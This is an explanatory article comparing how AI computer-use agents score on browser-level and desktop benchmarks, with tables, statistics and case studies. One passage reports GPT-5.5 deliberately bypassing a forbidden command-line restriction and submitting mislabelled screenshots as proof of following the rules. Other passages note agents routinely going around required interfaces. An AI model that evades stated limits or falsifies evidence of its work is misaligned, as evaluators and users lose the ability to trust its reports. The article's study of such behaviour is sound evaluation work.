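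Headlines often quote the partial score because it is higher. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, called Sai's partial score of 73% a "success rate" and concluded that roughly three-quarters of the tasks needed no human help, but Sai fully completed only 28% of them. A company that planned its staffing around the headline would expect people to step in on about one task in four, when the benchmark results suggest closer to three in four.

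OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for the model. Steel.dev identifies this as partial credit on a subset of the tasks, so comparing it with Claude Opus 5's 44.3% doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra finishes far more work.

Partial credit is still useful because it lets researchers see an agent improve before it can finish whole tasks, and a half-finished literature search may save its user some time. Partial credit would mean much less in the invoice example. An agent that corrected the spreadsheet and named it properly but uploaded the original could pass most of the checkpoints, and the client would still receive the uncorrected bill for €960.

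### Office programs in the browser

One could argue that desktop tests will matter less over time because so much office work has moved to web applications. If the designer keeps files in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, and edits them in Excel for the web, a browser-level agent can do most of the steps in the invoice task that it couldn't reach before. The agent can open the file in a tab, correct the hours, save a copy in an online folder and return to the portal's tab.

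Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) provides good evidence for this view. The benchmarking firm gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, with the files in a real OneDrive folder. The agents worked from screenshots and could reach the files only through the browser. A program checked the saved files item by item. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%.

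The few remaining errors had little to do with operating the software. Artificial Analysis examined the points lost by seven models and found that five of them, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost points mostly by misreading the screen and none through mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. All the points Opus 5.5 lost were on two tasks that required following a drawn line.

These web applications also require some skills associated with desktop software. Microsoft's programs draw much of their interface on a canvas, an area of the page that the browser treats as a single picture. The DOM therefore doesn't list the spreadsheet's cells, and an agent has to find them by sight, as it would in an installed program.

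If a company's staff work entirely in web applications, much of a desktop test might cover programs they never open. This objection is weaker when web applications have to work with other software. In the invoice task, the file must still go from the portal to OneDrive and back. Unless the two services can exchange files directly, it will pass through the user's computer, where the harness again replaces the download and the file window with commands.

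Other people work in programs that have no equivalent web version, or whose web version lacks a feature they need. High scores in Word and Excel are weak evidence that an agent can cut a video in Shotcut. The tasks from Artificial Analysis are also much shorter than those in *OSWORLD 2.0*, so the difference between 98% and 44% doesn't measure how much harder a desktop is than a browser.

### Simulated laboratory instruments

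When a program has no web version, an evaluator can build one. *LABOSBENCH* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this for eight scientific instruments, including electron microscopes and an X-ray diffraction machine. Testing agents on the real machines would be expensive and sometimes dangerous. The researchers also wanted to avoid the cost of running virtual machines, so they rebuilt each instrument's control panel as a web page and connected agents to it through Playwright.

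The simulated X-ray machine has eight subtasks. The agent chooses a specimen, opens the doors to load it, powers up the machine, sets the angles, step size and scan rate, runs the scan and saves the result. The eight instruments have 96 subtasks in total. A script inside each page records which ones the agent completes.

Zou and colleagues tested agents on single subtasks and on whole workflows. For a single subtask, the simulator starts with all the earlier subtasks already done. The best agent, which combined GPT-5.5 with a planning framework, averaged 81.4% on single subtasks, while people averaged 92.4%. GPT-5.5 on its own averaged 72.6%.

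GPT-5.5 completed whole workflows in 26.3% of runs. It succeeded in between 60% and 80% of runs on three instruments, but in none on the other five. Zou and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate over a long procedure. The subtask scores are rough, though, because each is based on two runs. On the X-ray machine, GPT-5.5 passed 62.5% of the separate subtasks and completed the whole workflow in six of ten runs, which would be surprisingly many if the subtask score precisely measured how often it fails at each step.

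The simulation preserves much of what makes the instruments hard to operate. The panels are crowded with specialised controls, and the agent has to use them in the right order. Some steps also depend on visual feedback. To focus the scanning electron microscope, for instance, the agent moves a control, judges whether the picture has become sharper and tries again. Zou and colleagues compared the resulting image with a reference image to measure how well the agent had focused, as well as whether it had used the control. A browser test can therefore cover skills very different from those used in ordinary web browsing.

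But the researchers acknowledge that a simulator can't fully reproduce hardware delays, uncertain calibration, safety limits or the ways real equipment fails. An agent that waits correctly for a simulated vacuum pump might still respond wrongly when a real one stops halfway. They ran no agents on physical instruments, so they didn't measure how well success in the simulator predicts success in a laboratory.

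The simulation also leaves out the files and other programs on the computer. In the simulated X-ray task, the agent saves the result by clicking one button. A scientist at a real instrument may have to name the file, put it in the right project folder and open it in a separate analysis program, much as the designer does with the invoice. The harness even supplies a command for choosing from drop-down menus. A developer could add a simulated file manager and a second program, but the agent would encounter only the dialogs and faults the developer had thought to include.

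Desktop benchmarks also rely on simulation. The bank and the email service in *OSWORLD 2.0* are replica websites, which the agent reaches through an ordinary browser window, as a user would. LabOSBench changes the program's surroundings as well as the program.

A laboratory could reasonably use the simulators to reject agents that can't focus a microscope or follow a procedure. It would also need to test the remaining agents on the real instrument's control software before letting them operate the instrument. Zou and colleagues recommend human supervision, restricted permissions, logs of every operation and safety interlocks (devices that block dangerous actions) before anyone connects an agent to physical equipment.

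## What testing on a full desktop leaves out

A desktop test doesn't necessarily cover everything a browser test does, even though the browser is one of the programs on the desktop. The agent can reach more of the computer, but a test gives evidence only about the interfaces the agent uses, the programs the evaluators have installed and the websites the tasks visit. A desktop test can cover few of these.

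### Tasks an agent can finish without the graphical interface

Epoch AI reviewed 361 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, leaving out eight that need a Google Drive account. It found that an agent can complete about 15% of the reviewed tasks using only a terminal. Another 30% are meant to be done in a graphical program, but terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. Almost half of the reviewed tasks therefore require little or no use of a graphical interface.

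Some tasks are meant to be done in the terminal. In one, LibreOffice Writer has frozen and the user asks the agent to force it to quit from the command line. Other tasks don't specify a method. To install a VS Code extension from a file, an agent can click through the program's menus or run `code --install-extension /home/user/test.vsix`, and the final-state check accepts either method.

Spreadsheet tasks are especially easy to script. One asks the agent to fill every blank cell in B1:E30 with the value in the cell above it. A person would do this in LibreOffice Calc, where the spreadsheet is already open. An agent can find the file and change it with openpyxl, a Python library for reading and writing Excel files:

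```python
for column in "BCDE":
    for row in range(2, 31):
        if sheet[f"{column}{row}"].value is None:
            sheet[f"{column}{row}"].value = sheet[f"{column}{row - 1}"].value
```

The script works from top to bottom, so consecutive blank cells receive the same value. The agent completes the task by saving the file, without selecting any cells.

Withholding a code tool doesn't necessarily stop an agent from using code. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install the Python libraries openpyxl and pandas in a run where the harness offered no separate tool for running code. The task was to collect contact details from several documents into a table. Epoch AI did not count how often agents did this.

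Its percentages are also based on two reviewers' judgements about what the tasks allow. One reviewer categorised every task, the other checked a random sample, and the published figures depend on how often they agreed.

In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran two GPT-5.5 agents on OSWorld. One received screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard, while the other had a command line and could not see the screen. The command-line agent completed 79.1% of the tasks, compared with 77.3% for the screenshot agent. It also needed about half as many steps per task, 14.3 against 29.0.

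The agents' success differs by only six or seven tasks, so the result is best treated as a tie. An AI judge scored both agents in place of OSWorld's own checks, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it could be too strict with the screenshot agent on tasks that are impossible by design. Results for single programs are even less precise. The command-line agent did better in GIMP by four tasks (57.7% against 42.3%) and worse in LibreOffice Writer by two (78.3% against 87.0%).

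The experiment suggests that Epoch AI's 45% is too low for newer models. The command-line agent scored 79%, so even if it completed every task that Epoch AI considered scriptable, at least 34 percentage points would have to come from tasks that Epoch AI thought needed more use of the interface. A few of those may be impossible tasks, which make up about 8% of the benchmark and which an agent passes by reporting that the program can't do what the user wants.

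Shortcuts also introduce new mistakes. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.4 edited a Word document directly on disk and then opened it in LibreOffice Writer, which still showed the old version. The agent concluded that its edit had failed, repeated the procedure and overwrote the corrected file with an outdated one. A person working in Writer would have seen each change as they made it.

### What a high OSWorld score shows

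According to Epoch AI, a near-perfect score would mean that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux with popular, mostly free programs. But without inspecting the runs, readers can't tell whether the agent can find a control on a crowded screen, drag an object to the right place or recover after opening the wrong menu.

A change in the score is even harder to interpret. If a new model gains five points, it may have become better at clicking, writing scripts or guessing what a vague instruction means. In one task, the agent has to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left. This could mean moving the box or the text inside it, and two of the slides have several boxes grouped together. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was clear enough to follow.

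The tasks also change. After the large repair of July 2025, OSWorld's developers altered about another 10% of the instructions, so two scores published months apart may come from different versions of the test.

About 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live data from the internet. In one, the agent must find the cheapest New York hotel for two adults next weekend. The grading program looks for elements at exact positions in the structure of TripAdvisor's page. If TripAdvisor rearranges the page, the program will fail an agent that finds the right hotel, lowering its score even though its ability has not changed. Browser tests on live websites have the same weakness, and running the browser inside a full desktop does not remove it.

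### Structured text outside the browser

An agent that reads the screen as structured text usually gets better information from a web page than from the rest of the desktop, where it has to rely on accessibility trees. Liu and colleagues found that these trees were uneven in quality when they collected their training data.

On Ubuntu, the trees were full of containers that a user can't click, particularly in Chrome. Liu and colleagues removed headings, paragraphs and sections, then discarded any large box that mostly surrounded a smaller one. The trees also listed controls that other elements had covered.

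In some Ubuntu programs, every position in the tree was wrong just after the program opened. Suppose the tree lists a Save button at (300, 120) when it is at (300, 160). An agent that uses the tree's positions will click 40 pixels too high, perhaps on a different button. Liu and colleagues found that a few random clicks in the window corrected the positions. An evaluator who didn't know this could easily blame the agent for the missed clicks.

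On macOS, the tree for System Settings left out the controls in the right-hand part of the window, where users change most settings. An agent relying on the tree could find a category such as Bluetooth but not the switch to turn it off. Liu and colleagues recovered the missing controls with OmniParser, a program that detects buttons and other elements in a screenshot. They also had to convert positions, because macOS gives them in units that can differ from screenshot pixels. On a display with a scale factor of 2, a button at (400, 300) in the tree is at (800, 600) in the screenshot.

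Win32, the standard Windows interface for inspecting programs, returned an incomplete tree for the code editor PyCharm. PyCharm runs on Java, and a separate interface called Java Access Bridge returned the complete tree. A harness that uses only Win32 would therefore not show an agent the parts of PyCharm that only Java Access Bridge returned.

The DOM avoids many of these problems. A script in the page can measure an element's exact rectangle and check which element is on top at any point, so the harness can filter out most of what a user can't see. But the DOM has its own errors. Liu and colleagues found ordinary images that websites had labelled as buttons, and hidden elements that got past their filters. A video player's controls could also disappear after the script read the page but before it took the screenshot.

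Liu and colleagues give examples but no error rates, so they don't show how often a faulty accessibility tree would make an agent fail. Still, *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six platforms using only screenshots, partly because accessibility information can be incomplete or missing.

Using only screenshots is fairer for comparing platforms, but it leaves agents that read structured text untested. A company whose product reads the DOM would learn little about how well the product finds elements on a page. Evaluators can fix this for web pages by giving the desktop agent the open page's DOM, but they have no equally good source of structured text for System Settings.

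### Operating systems and installed programs

Each test machine runs one operating system, usually in one language, with the programs that the evaluators have been able to install.

WindowsAgentArena, which applies OSWorld's approach to Windows, has 154 tasks in about a dozen programs, while OSWorld covers nine programs. Benchmarks for macOS came later. *macOSWorld* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) has 202 tasks in 30 programs and lists 28 of them as exclusive to Apple's system, including the presentation program Keynote and the video editor iMovie. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has 676 tasks in 25 programs, but these are 169 tasks in four versions each, with different wording, file names and dates.

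Licences explain part of the delay. To comply with Apple's terms, Yang and colleagues ran macOS on Apple computers rented through Amazon's cloud service. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a family of computer-use models, reports a run of MacAgentBench on 30 physical Mac minis. Shen and colleagues leave each evaluator to activate Windows and supply Apple hardware for the macOS and iPhone tasks.

Fu and colleagues used a cheaper setup, a virtual machine without Apple's graphics hardware, but this narrowed the test because they dropped any task that behaved differently there than on a real Mac. They also tied the benchmark to one version of macOS. They had to rewrite the grading scripts for 63 tasks borrowed from an older benchmark because Apple had since changed the programs' layouts and scripting commands.

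Published benchmarks also lean towards free programs. A researcher can put GIMP and LibreOffice on a virtual machine and publish it for anyone to download, but can't give away copies of Photoshop that way. Liu and colleagues did collect training screenshots from Photoshop, AutoCAD and SolidWorks, which designers and engineers use all day. But an architecture firm may find that none of the published benchmarks includes the program its staff mainly use.

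Most desktop tests are also in English. Yang and colleagues translated the instructions and the macOS interface into four more languages. In Arabic, which runs from right to left, the six agents they tested did 28.8% worse on average than in English. Those agents date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but testing them in English would not show whether they do. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks on Windows, lists its mainly single-language interface as a limitation.

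Epoch AI suspected that OSWorld's dependence on Ubuntu was not a big problem. Skills learned on one operating system partly carry over to others, and AI developers have good reason to train their models on the systems that most people use. Epoch AI thought that, if anything, scores on Ubuntu might understate agents' ability on Windows.

Results from Shen and colleagues suggest the opposite. They gave agents 48 tasks on each platform, adjusted so that people would need a similar number of steps everywhere. The table shows success rates on the three desktop systems and on the web.

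| | Ubuntu | Windows | macOS | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6% | 78.4% | 79.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8% | 58.3% | 39.6% | 81.3% |

All three models did better than people on Ubuntu and worse on Windows and macOS. With 48 tasks per platform, each task is worth about two percentage points, so small differences mean little. But Gemini 4 Argon's score fell by 56 points between Ubuntu and macOS, far too much to be explained by chance. Gemini would have ranked first if the models had been tested only on Ubuntu, but it was the weakest of the three on macOS.

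It is less clear why the scores differ so much. Developers may have built their agents mostly on Ubuntu, because many desktop benchmarks run there. The tasks also use different software on each system, and nine of the programs that Shen and colleagues wrote for the benchmark are web applications hosted in the Linux environment. If many of the Ubuntu tasks use those applications, agents may score higher there partly because they are familiar with web pages. Whatever the cause, a high score on Ubuntu is weak evidence that an agent can do the same work on a Mac.

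### How much of the web a desktop test covers

Desktop tests have to divide their tasks among many programs, so few tasks are left for the web. Some of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks hardly involve a website. In one, a user complains that Chrome opens funbrain.com every time it starts, which the agent can fix by changing a browser setting. Other OSWorld tasks use the browser with a second program, but often just to fetch a file or a fact.

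Yang and colleagues included fewer web tasks in macOSWorld because other benchmarks already covered browsing. Shen and colleagues include 48 web tasks. Fu and colleagues list 108 tasks under "Internet", but these come from 27 original tasks, and the category includes email.

Web benchmarks are much larger than desktop ones. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 2,350 tasks on 137 websites for Mind2Web and 643 tasks on 15 websites for WebVoyager. WebArena has 812 tasks, but they come from only 241 templates and five or six sites, depending on how one counts the sites.

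The number of websites can matter more than the number of tasks. Sites differ in how they handle dates, filters, logins and error messages. An agent that can't operate the calendar on one airline's site may fail every booking task there, so the tenth such task adds little information.

Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks with n tasks on each site, and let ρ measure how strongly results on the same site go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the agent passes all of them or none). For predicting success on other websites, the benchmark is worth about N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent tasks. Nobody has published ρ for these benchmarks, but a value of 0.2 illustrates the effect:

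| Benchmark | Tasks | Websites | Equivalent independent tasks if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 2,350 | 137 | about 555 |
| WebVoyager | 643 | 15 | about 69 |
| WebArena | 812 | 5 | about 24 |

By the same formula, a desktop test with 48 web tasks spread over 24 sites would be equivalent to 40 independent tasks, which is more than WebArena's equivalent. The complaint that desktop tests sample the web thinly is therefore much stronger when they are compared with Mind2Web than with WebArena, which has many tasks on a few sites.

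Mind2Web covers many websites, but it uses recorded pages, and an agent earns credit for choosing the same next action as the person who made the recording. The agent can't try a different route or recover from a mistake, as it could on a working website. An evaluator who wants both many sites and real interaction has to use live websites, as WebVoyager does, and accept that they change.

### Restricted actions, more platforms and self-hosted sites

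Supporters of desktop tests can fairly object that these gaps come from particular benchmarks. An evaluator using operating-system-level control can forbid scripts, include systems other than Ubuntu and cover many websites, and newer benchmarks have improved on all three points.

The simplest way to stop shortcuts is to forbid them. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents work, instructs OpenAI's coding agent Codex to reach the test desktop only through the interface provided. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), a matched comparison of graphical and command-line agents, also sets its limits in the prompt.

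An agent may ignore instructions about how to do a task. Li and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-5.5 had to reorder five sections of a document using the Navigator panel in LibreOffice Writer and submit screenshots of the panel in use. The agent noted in its reasoning that direct command-line access wasn't allowed. It then unpacked the document, rearranged the sections in the underlying file and submitted pictures of other dialog boxes labelled as the Navigator. A check of only the document's final order would have accepted this work, but Li and colleagues' judge also examined the agent's actions and gave the run a score of zero.

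*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 went around the visible interface in about 33% of tasks. Evaluators can enforce a restriction by removing the terminal, but they must also check the other programs, because some, such as VS Code, have their own terminals.

A strict ban can also make a test less realistic. Fu and colleagues tested the same models with only a mouse and keyboard and then in OpenClaw, an agent program with a command line, access to Apple's scripting language and a library of ready-made skills. GPT-5.4's score rose only from 58.4% to 60.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 39.2% to 73.7%. A buyer who tested with only a mouse and keyboard would therefore choose GPT-5.4, even though Claude did better in OpenClaw. Fu and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's lead mainly to the skill library, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the command line. But they do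 show that a test should permit the same tools the agent will have at work.

Scores on the same benchmark can also come from agents with different tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on long tasks, gave its agent a separate tool for shell commands in its tests on OSWorld 2.0, whereas the agents in the main official results typically had only graphical actions.

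Li and colleagues wrote 114 tasks meant to require both graphical and command-line work. In one example, the agent notices a burst of errors on a monitoring dashboard, edits the web server's configuration file and checks the dashboard again. Agents with both kinds of tool completed up to 41.2% of the tasks, compared with at most 3.5% with only a command line and at most 1.8% with only graphical tools. The 1.8% figure exaggerates how much the tasks need a command line, because screenshots filled the models' context windows before the tasks were finished. The tasks make it hard for an agent to avoid the screen entirely, but they don't show how well it would manage with a program that can't be controlled from the command line.

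Testing on more operating systems does not necessarily add more graphical work either. *Agents' Last Exam* has more than 1,000 tasks from professional fields on Windows and Linux, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Only 34% of its public tasks name a graphical program as the main tool, according to *OSWORLD 2.0*.

Shen and colleagues have gone furthest in adding platforms. To avoid needing accounts and commercial services, they wrote 18 programs themselves, including a shop, a bank and a 3D editor. These programs support 180 of the benchmark's 300 tasks and allow tests that would be too risky on a real service. In the simulated bank, one agent submitted the same transfer twice, but no real money was at risk. However, success in an imitation 3D editor doesn't show that an agent can use the menus, shortcuts and file formats of a commercial one.

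OSWorld 2.0 uses 31 self-hosted websites, which give it more variety than WebArena and stay the same from one run to the next. But they don't expose the agent to the redesigned pages and anti-bot checks found on the public web. An agent that will book travel on whichever sites its users choose has to deal with both, so its developers would still need to test it on a wide range of live sites.

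## What happens when agents are tested at both levels

A direct comparison of browser-level and operating-system-level control requires tasks that an agent can complete either way. SCUBA, a 2025 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, has 300 such tasks, all in Salesforce, a web application where companies keep records of customers, sales and support requests. An agent can use Salesforce through an automation tool or by operating a browser on a desktop.

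### Salesforce tasks in a browser and on a desktop

Dai and colleagues interviewed Salesforce users, including administrators and sales staff, and turned their work into 60 templates with five tasks each. In one task, the agent sets up a queue (a shared list of incoming work), chooses the kind of record it holds and adds two members. In a longer task, the agent defines a sales territory by industry and account type, which takes a person 31 steps over eight pages. After each run, a program checks the agent's answer or the records and settings in Salesforce.

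Each agent had up to 50 steps and 90 minutes per task. The browser agents ran in headless browsers through browser-use, an open-source program that lets AI models control web pages. The desktop agents used a browser on a complete Ubuntu desktop.

The researchers also tested every agent with demonstrations. People completed tasks, and GPT-5 turned the records of their clicks into short written plans, with steps such as opening the user settings and clicking "New Queue". Each agent received two plans along with its task. In some cases one plan described the agent's exact task, and in others both described similar tasks.

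| Agent | Success | Minutes per task | Cost per task | Success with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Browser-level control** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 51.33% | 19.3 | $0.55 | 53.85% |
| o3 | 45.67% | 21.4 | $0.56 | 50.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.67% | 11.3 | $1.16 | 46.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.00% | 7.3 | $0.24 | 46.15% |
| **Operating-system-level control** | | | | |
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | 39.00% | 25.1 | $1.17 | 40.38% |
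| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.00% | 8.0 | $1.44 | 47.69% |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 16.00% | 5.8 | $0.59 | 28.85% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 2.67% | 6.1 | not given | 9.16% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 0.67% | 20.5 | not given | 5.38% |

The times and costs are for the runs without demonstrations. The last two agents are small open models that the researchers ran on their own hardware. All of these results date from 2025, and the commercial developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so the gaps may have changed in size.

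Claude Sonnet 4 allows the closest comparison because it ran at both levels without help from a second model. It completed 104 tasks through the browser and 81 on the desktop. The desktop runs took more steps but were still faster, at about 14 seconds per step compared with 28 in the browser. Dai and colleagues attribute the browser agents' slowness to the AI services' response times and to the design of browser-use, which splits the work between several agents.

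Claude did slightly better on the desktop than in the browser, but only with demonstrations. Of the two agents based on GPT-5, the browser agent led by about 12 points without demonstrations and 13 with them. The desktop agent, Agent S2.5, uses GPT-5 to plan and the much smaller UI-TARS-1.5-7B to locate each control on the screen.

### How many tasks the demonstration runs covered

The scores with demonstrations don't fit a set of 300 tasks. Claude's 46.15% would mean completing 138.45 tasks. But it matches 120 tasks out of 260, and 47.69% matches 124 out of 260. Eight of the nine scores match a whole number of tasks out of 260. Dai and colleagues give no separate task count for these runs and don't mention leaving any tasks out.

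The missing 40 tasks matter because an agent's score can rise if the omitted tasks were hard ones. The paper's appendix makes it possible to check, since it gives each agent's relative improvement over its runs without demonstrations. It does so separately for tasks with an exact demonstration and tasks with only similar ones. For Claude in the browser, the improvements were 26.00% and 26.67%, which fit a rise from 50 completed tasks to 63 and from 45 to 57. On the desktop they were 60.00% and 44.44%, which fit a rise from 45 to 72 and from 36 to 52. Adding these up gives Claude's results on the same 260 tasks:

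| Claude Sonnet 4 | All 300 tasks, no demonstrations | 260 tasks, no demonstrations | 260 tasks, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 104 (34.7%) | 95 (36.5%) | 120 (46.2%) |
| Desktop | 81 (27.0%) | 81 (31.2%) | 124 (47.7%) |

If this reconstruction is right, Claude completed nine of the missing tasks through the browser and none on the desktop. The browser's lead therefore shrinks from 23 tasks to 14 before counting the effect of the demonstrations, which added 25 tasks in the browser and 43 on the desktop. The final difference of four tasks is effectively a tie, especially since the models' outputs were partly random and a second run could easily have changed a few results.

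The demonstrations also suggest that missed clicks were not the main reason Claude did worse on the desktop. The demonstrations closed the gap even though they described only where to go in Salesforce, not where anything was on the screen. Dai and colleagues likewise credit the demonstrations mainly with improving the agents' planning, and report that desktop agents still clicked in the wrong place.

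### Why the gaps do not isolate the level of control

The two groups of agents differed in much more than how much of the computer they could reach:

| | Browser agents | Desktop agents |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Page screenshot with a numbered box around each control, plus a text list of the controls | Plain screenshot of the whole desktop |
| Clicking | By the control's number | By screen coordinates |
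| Other actions | Opening an address, choosing from a drop-down, searching Google, asking a model to extract data from the page | Mouse and keyboard input |
| Agent program | A modified version of browser-use | A modified version of OSWorld's agent program, or a separate system such as Agent S2.5 |

In one queue task, Claude had to select "Case" from a list and press an arrow button to add it. On the desktop, it correctly decided to press the button but gave the coordinates (378, 693), which were on the word "Add" beside the arrow. Through the browser, it asked to click control number 121.

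The missed click led to a second mistake. The desktop agent's history contained its past actions but only the latest screenshot. Claude treated the recorded click as successful and moved on to adding members, although the list of selected objects was still empty. Agent S2.5 also missed the button, but its program made it review each previous action. It noticed the empty list, tried again and completed the task.

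Neither mistake follows from operating-system-level control. A browser-only agent that clicks by coordinates can miss the same button, and a desktop agent can avoid the error if it receives a numbered list of controls. The recovery depended on Agent S2.5's review step, which a developer could add at either level.

Dai and colleagues also rewrote the part of browser-use that reads the DOM. The original version missed some of Salesforce's controls, including that arrow button, which made many tasks impossible. The new version detects more controls and handles pages embedded within other pages. Without these changes, they say, the browser agents would have scored much lower. They adjusted the desktop agents too, for example by changing their instructions, but those agents did not need information about how Salesforce builds its pages.

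The 34.67% score came from a browser agent whose parser had been adapted to one web application. Adapting the parser is legitimate, and a company that relies on Salesforce might well pay for it. But the same model could score much lower if an evaluator connected the standard version of browser-use to a different business application.

The tasks also favour browser-level control, because none requires a second program on the desktop. Dai and colleagues acknowledge in slides for a 2026 conference that realistic business workflows involve several platforms.

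The confounding can be written out. Let s(level, format) be a model's success rate at a given level of control with a given observation format. SCUBA compares browser control with text and pixels against desktop control with pixels alone, and that difference is the sum of two others:

s(browser, text) − s(desktop, pixels) = [s(browser, text) − s(browser, pixels)] + [s(browser, pixels) − s(desktop, pixels)]

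The first bracket is the benefit of structured text, and the second is the effect of the level of control. For Claude without demonstrations, the two add up to 7.67 points. If structured text added 10 points, for example, browser-level control lowered the score by 2.33. SCUBA has no browser agent that worked from plain screenshots, so the two effects can't be separated using its results. A benefit of this size from structured text is plausible, since GPT-4V gained about seven points on OSWorld when it received the accessibility tree as well as screenshots. The sum also leaves out differences in actions and agent design, which would need their own terms.

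### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

An evaluator could isolate the level of control by running one visible browser on one virtual machine and changing only how the agent is connected to it. In half of the runs, the harness would take page screenshots and send clicks through Playwright. In the other half, it would take screenshots of the whole desktop and send clicks through the operating system. The rest should stay the same:

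- the model, its instructions, its memory of earlier steps and any step in which it reviews its own work;
- the observation format, with the page drawn at the same size in both kinds of screenshot;
- the basic actions, such as clicking by coordinates, typing and scrolling;
- the tasks, the starting state and the final-state check;
- the limits on steps, time and spending.

Some differences can't be removed because they come with the level of control. For example, a browser-level agent needs a command to open a web address. The evaluator can supply that command but should report how often the agent uses it.

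Tasks that are impossible at one level need a separate count. If evaluators delete them, as Liu and colleagues did when they revised their web benchmark, the result measures how well an agent works at each level on tasks that are possible at both. If they keep them and mark them as failures, the result also reflects how many tasks are impossible at each level. A company might want either figure, but a single score that mixes the two would be hard to use.

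The evaluator could also measure the effect of the observation format by running four versions of the agent, with and without structured text at each level. These runs would supply both bracketed terms in the sum above and show whether structured text helps more in a browser than on a desktop, where accessibility trees are often less reliable.

The evaluator should also publish the result of each task, because two runs with the same score can succeed on quite different tasks. Suppose that out of N tasks, b succeed only through the browser and c succeed only on the desktop. The difference in scores is (b − c)/N, and its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about √(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N. Claude's browser lead on SCUBA was 23 tasks out of 300, or 7.7 points. If b was 33 and c was 10, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and the lead would be strong evidence of a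 real difference. If b was 73 and c was 50, the standard error would be 3.7 points, and the evidence would be much weaker. Tasks from the same template also tend to succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty would be larger in both cases.

### A matched comparison of screens and commands

*GUI vs. CLI* uses a similar method to compare agents that operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard with agents that use commands. Both kinds work with programs on a full Ubuntu machine, so the results don't measure the effect of restricting an agent to a browser. But the way the researchers matched the two sides is a useful model for a test that does.

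The researchers prepared 440 tasks in 18 programs. Many of the original instructions explained which menus to use, which would have favoured the agents working on screen. They rewrote these instructions to describe only the result. For example, one task asks for three audio tracks named Drums, Bass and Synth, in that order, in a saved project. They also removed tasks that made sense in only one interface. Both kinds of agent then had the same instructions, starting files and final-state check.

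The command agents used CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands for controlling ordinary programs. They could run these commands and inspect files, but they were told not to edit the files directly. This rule kept the experiment from becoming a test of general programming ability.

| Model | On screen | With commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% (188 seconds) |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% (456 seconds) | 24.3% (254 seconds) |
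| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% (346 seconds) | 24.3% (249 seconds) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% (245 seconds) | 25.2% (209 seconds) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 38.6% (1,421 seconds) | not tested |
| EvoCUA-32B | 23.9% (254 seconds) | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.3% (1,307 seconds) | not tested |

The three models tested both ways scored 24 to 35 percentage points higher on screen than with commands. The researchers suspected that the commands were at fault, so they compared them with the checkpoints in the grading program. The original commands could reliably produce only 37.6% of the required results, so an agent might understand a task and still lack a command for it.

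They then had GPT-5.5 add and repair commands until every checkpoint was reachable, and ran the 440 tasks again. The table below compares the best screen-based agent with GPT-5.5 before and after the repairs. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of work | Tasks | GPT-5.4 on screen | GPT-5.5, original commands | GPT-5.5, repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 51 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
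| Audio | 49 | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 49 | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Engineering and 3D design | 49 | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Graphics debugging | 41 | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Documents | 39 | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Video and streaming | 38 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 36 | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Presentations | 32 | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Communication (Zoom) | 20 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
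| Game development | 19 | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Web (Chrome) | 17 | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| **All tasks** | **440** | **59.1%** | **48.2%** | **69.3%** |

The repairs reversed the overall ranking. However, GPT-5.5 had access to the grading code while it made them, so 69.3% is an upper limit for these tasks and not a fair estimate of what commands can achieve elsewhere. Scores fell by three tasks for documents and two for spreadsheets. Repairs shouldn't normally make an agent worse, so these drops may show how much the results vary between runs.

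Surprisingly, the command agent did well in visual design even before the repairs, because many of those tasks were about structure. One task was to draw a diagram with 12 labelled shapes and at least nine connecting lines. The command agent can create and join the shapes with a few commands, while an agent working on screen has to place each shape and drag every line.

The researchers also examined 80 failures from the best agent of each kind. They traced 93.8% of the command agent's failures to missing or faulty commands. For the on-screen agent, 61.3% of failures came from carrying out steps wrongly or incompletely, and 38.7% from not finding the right control.

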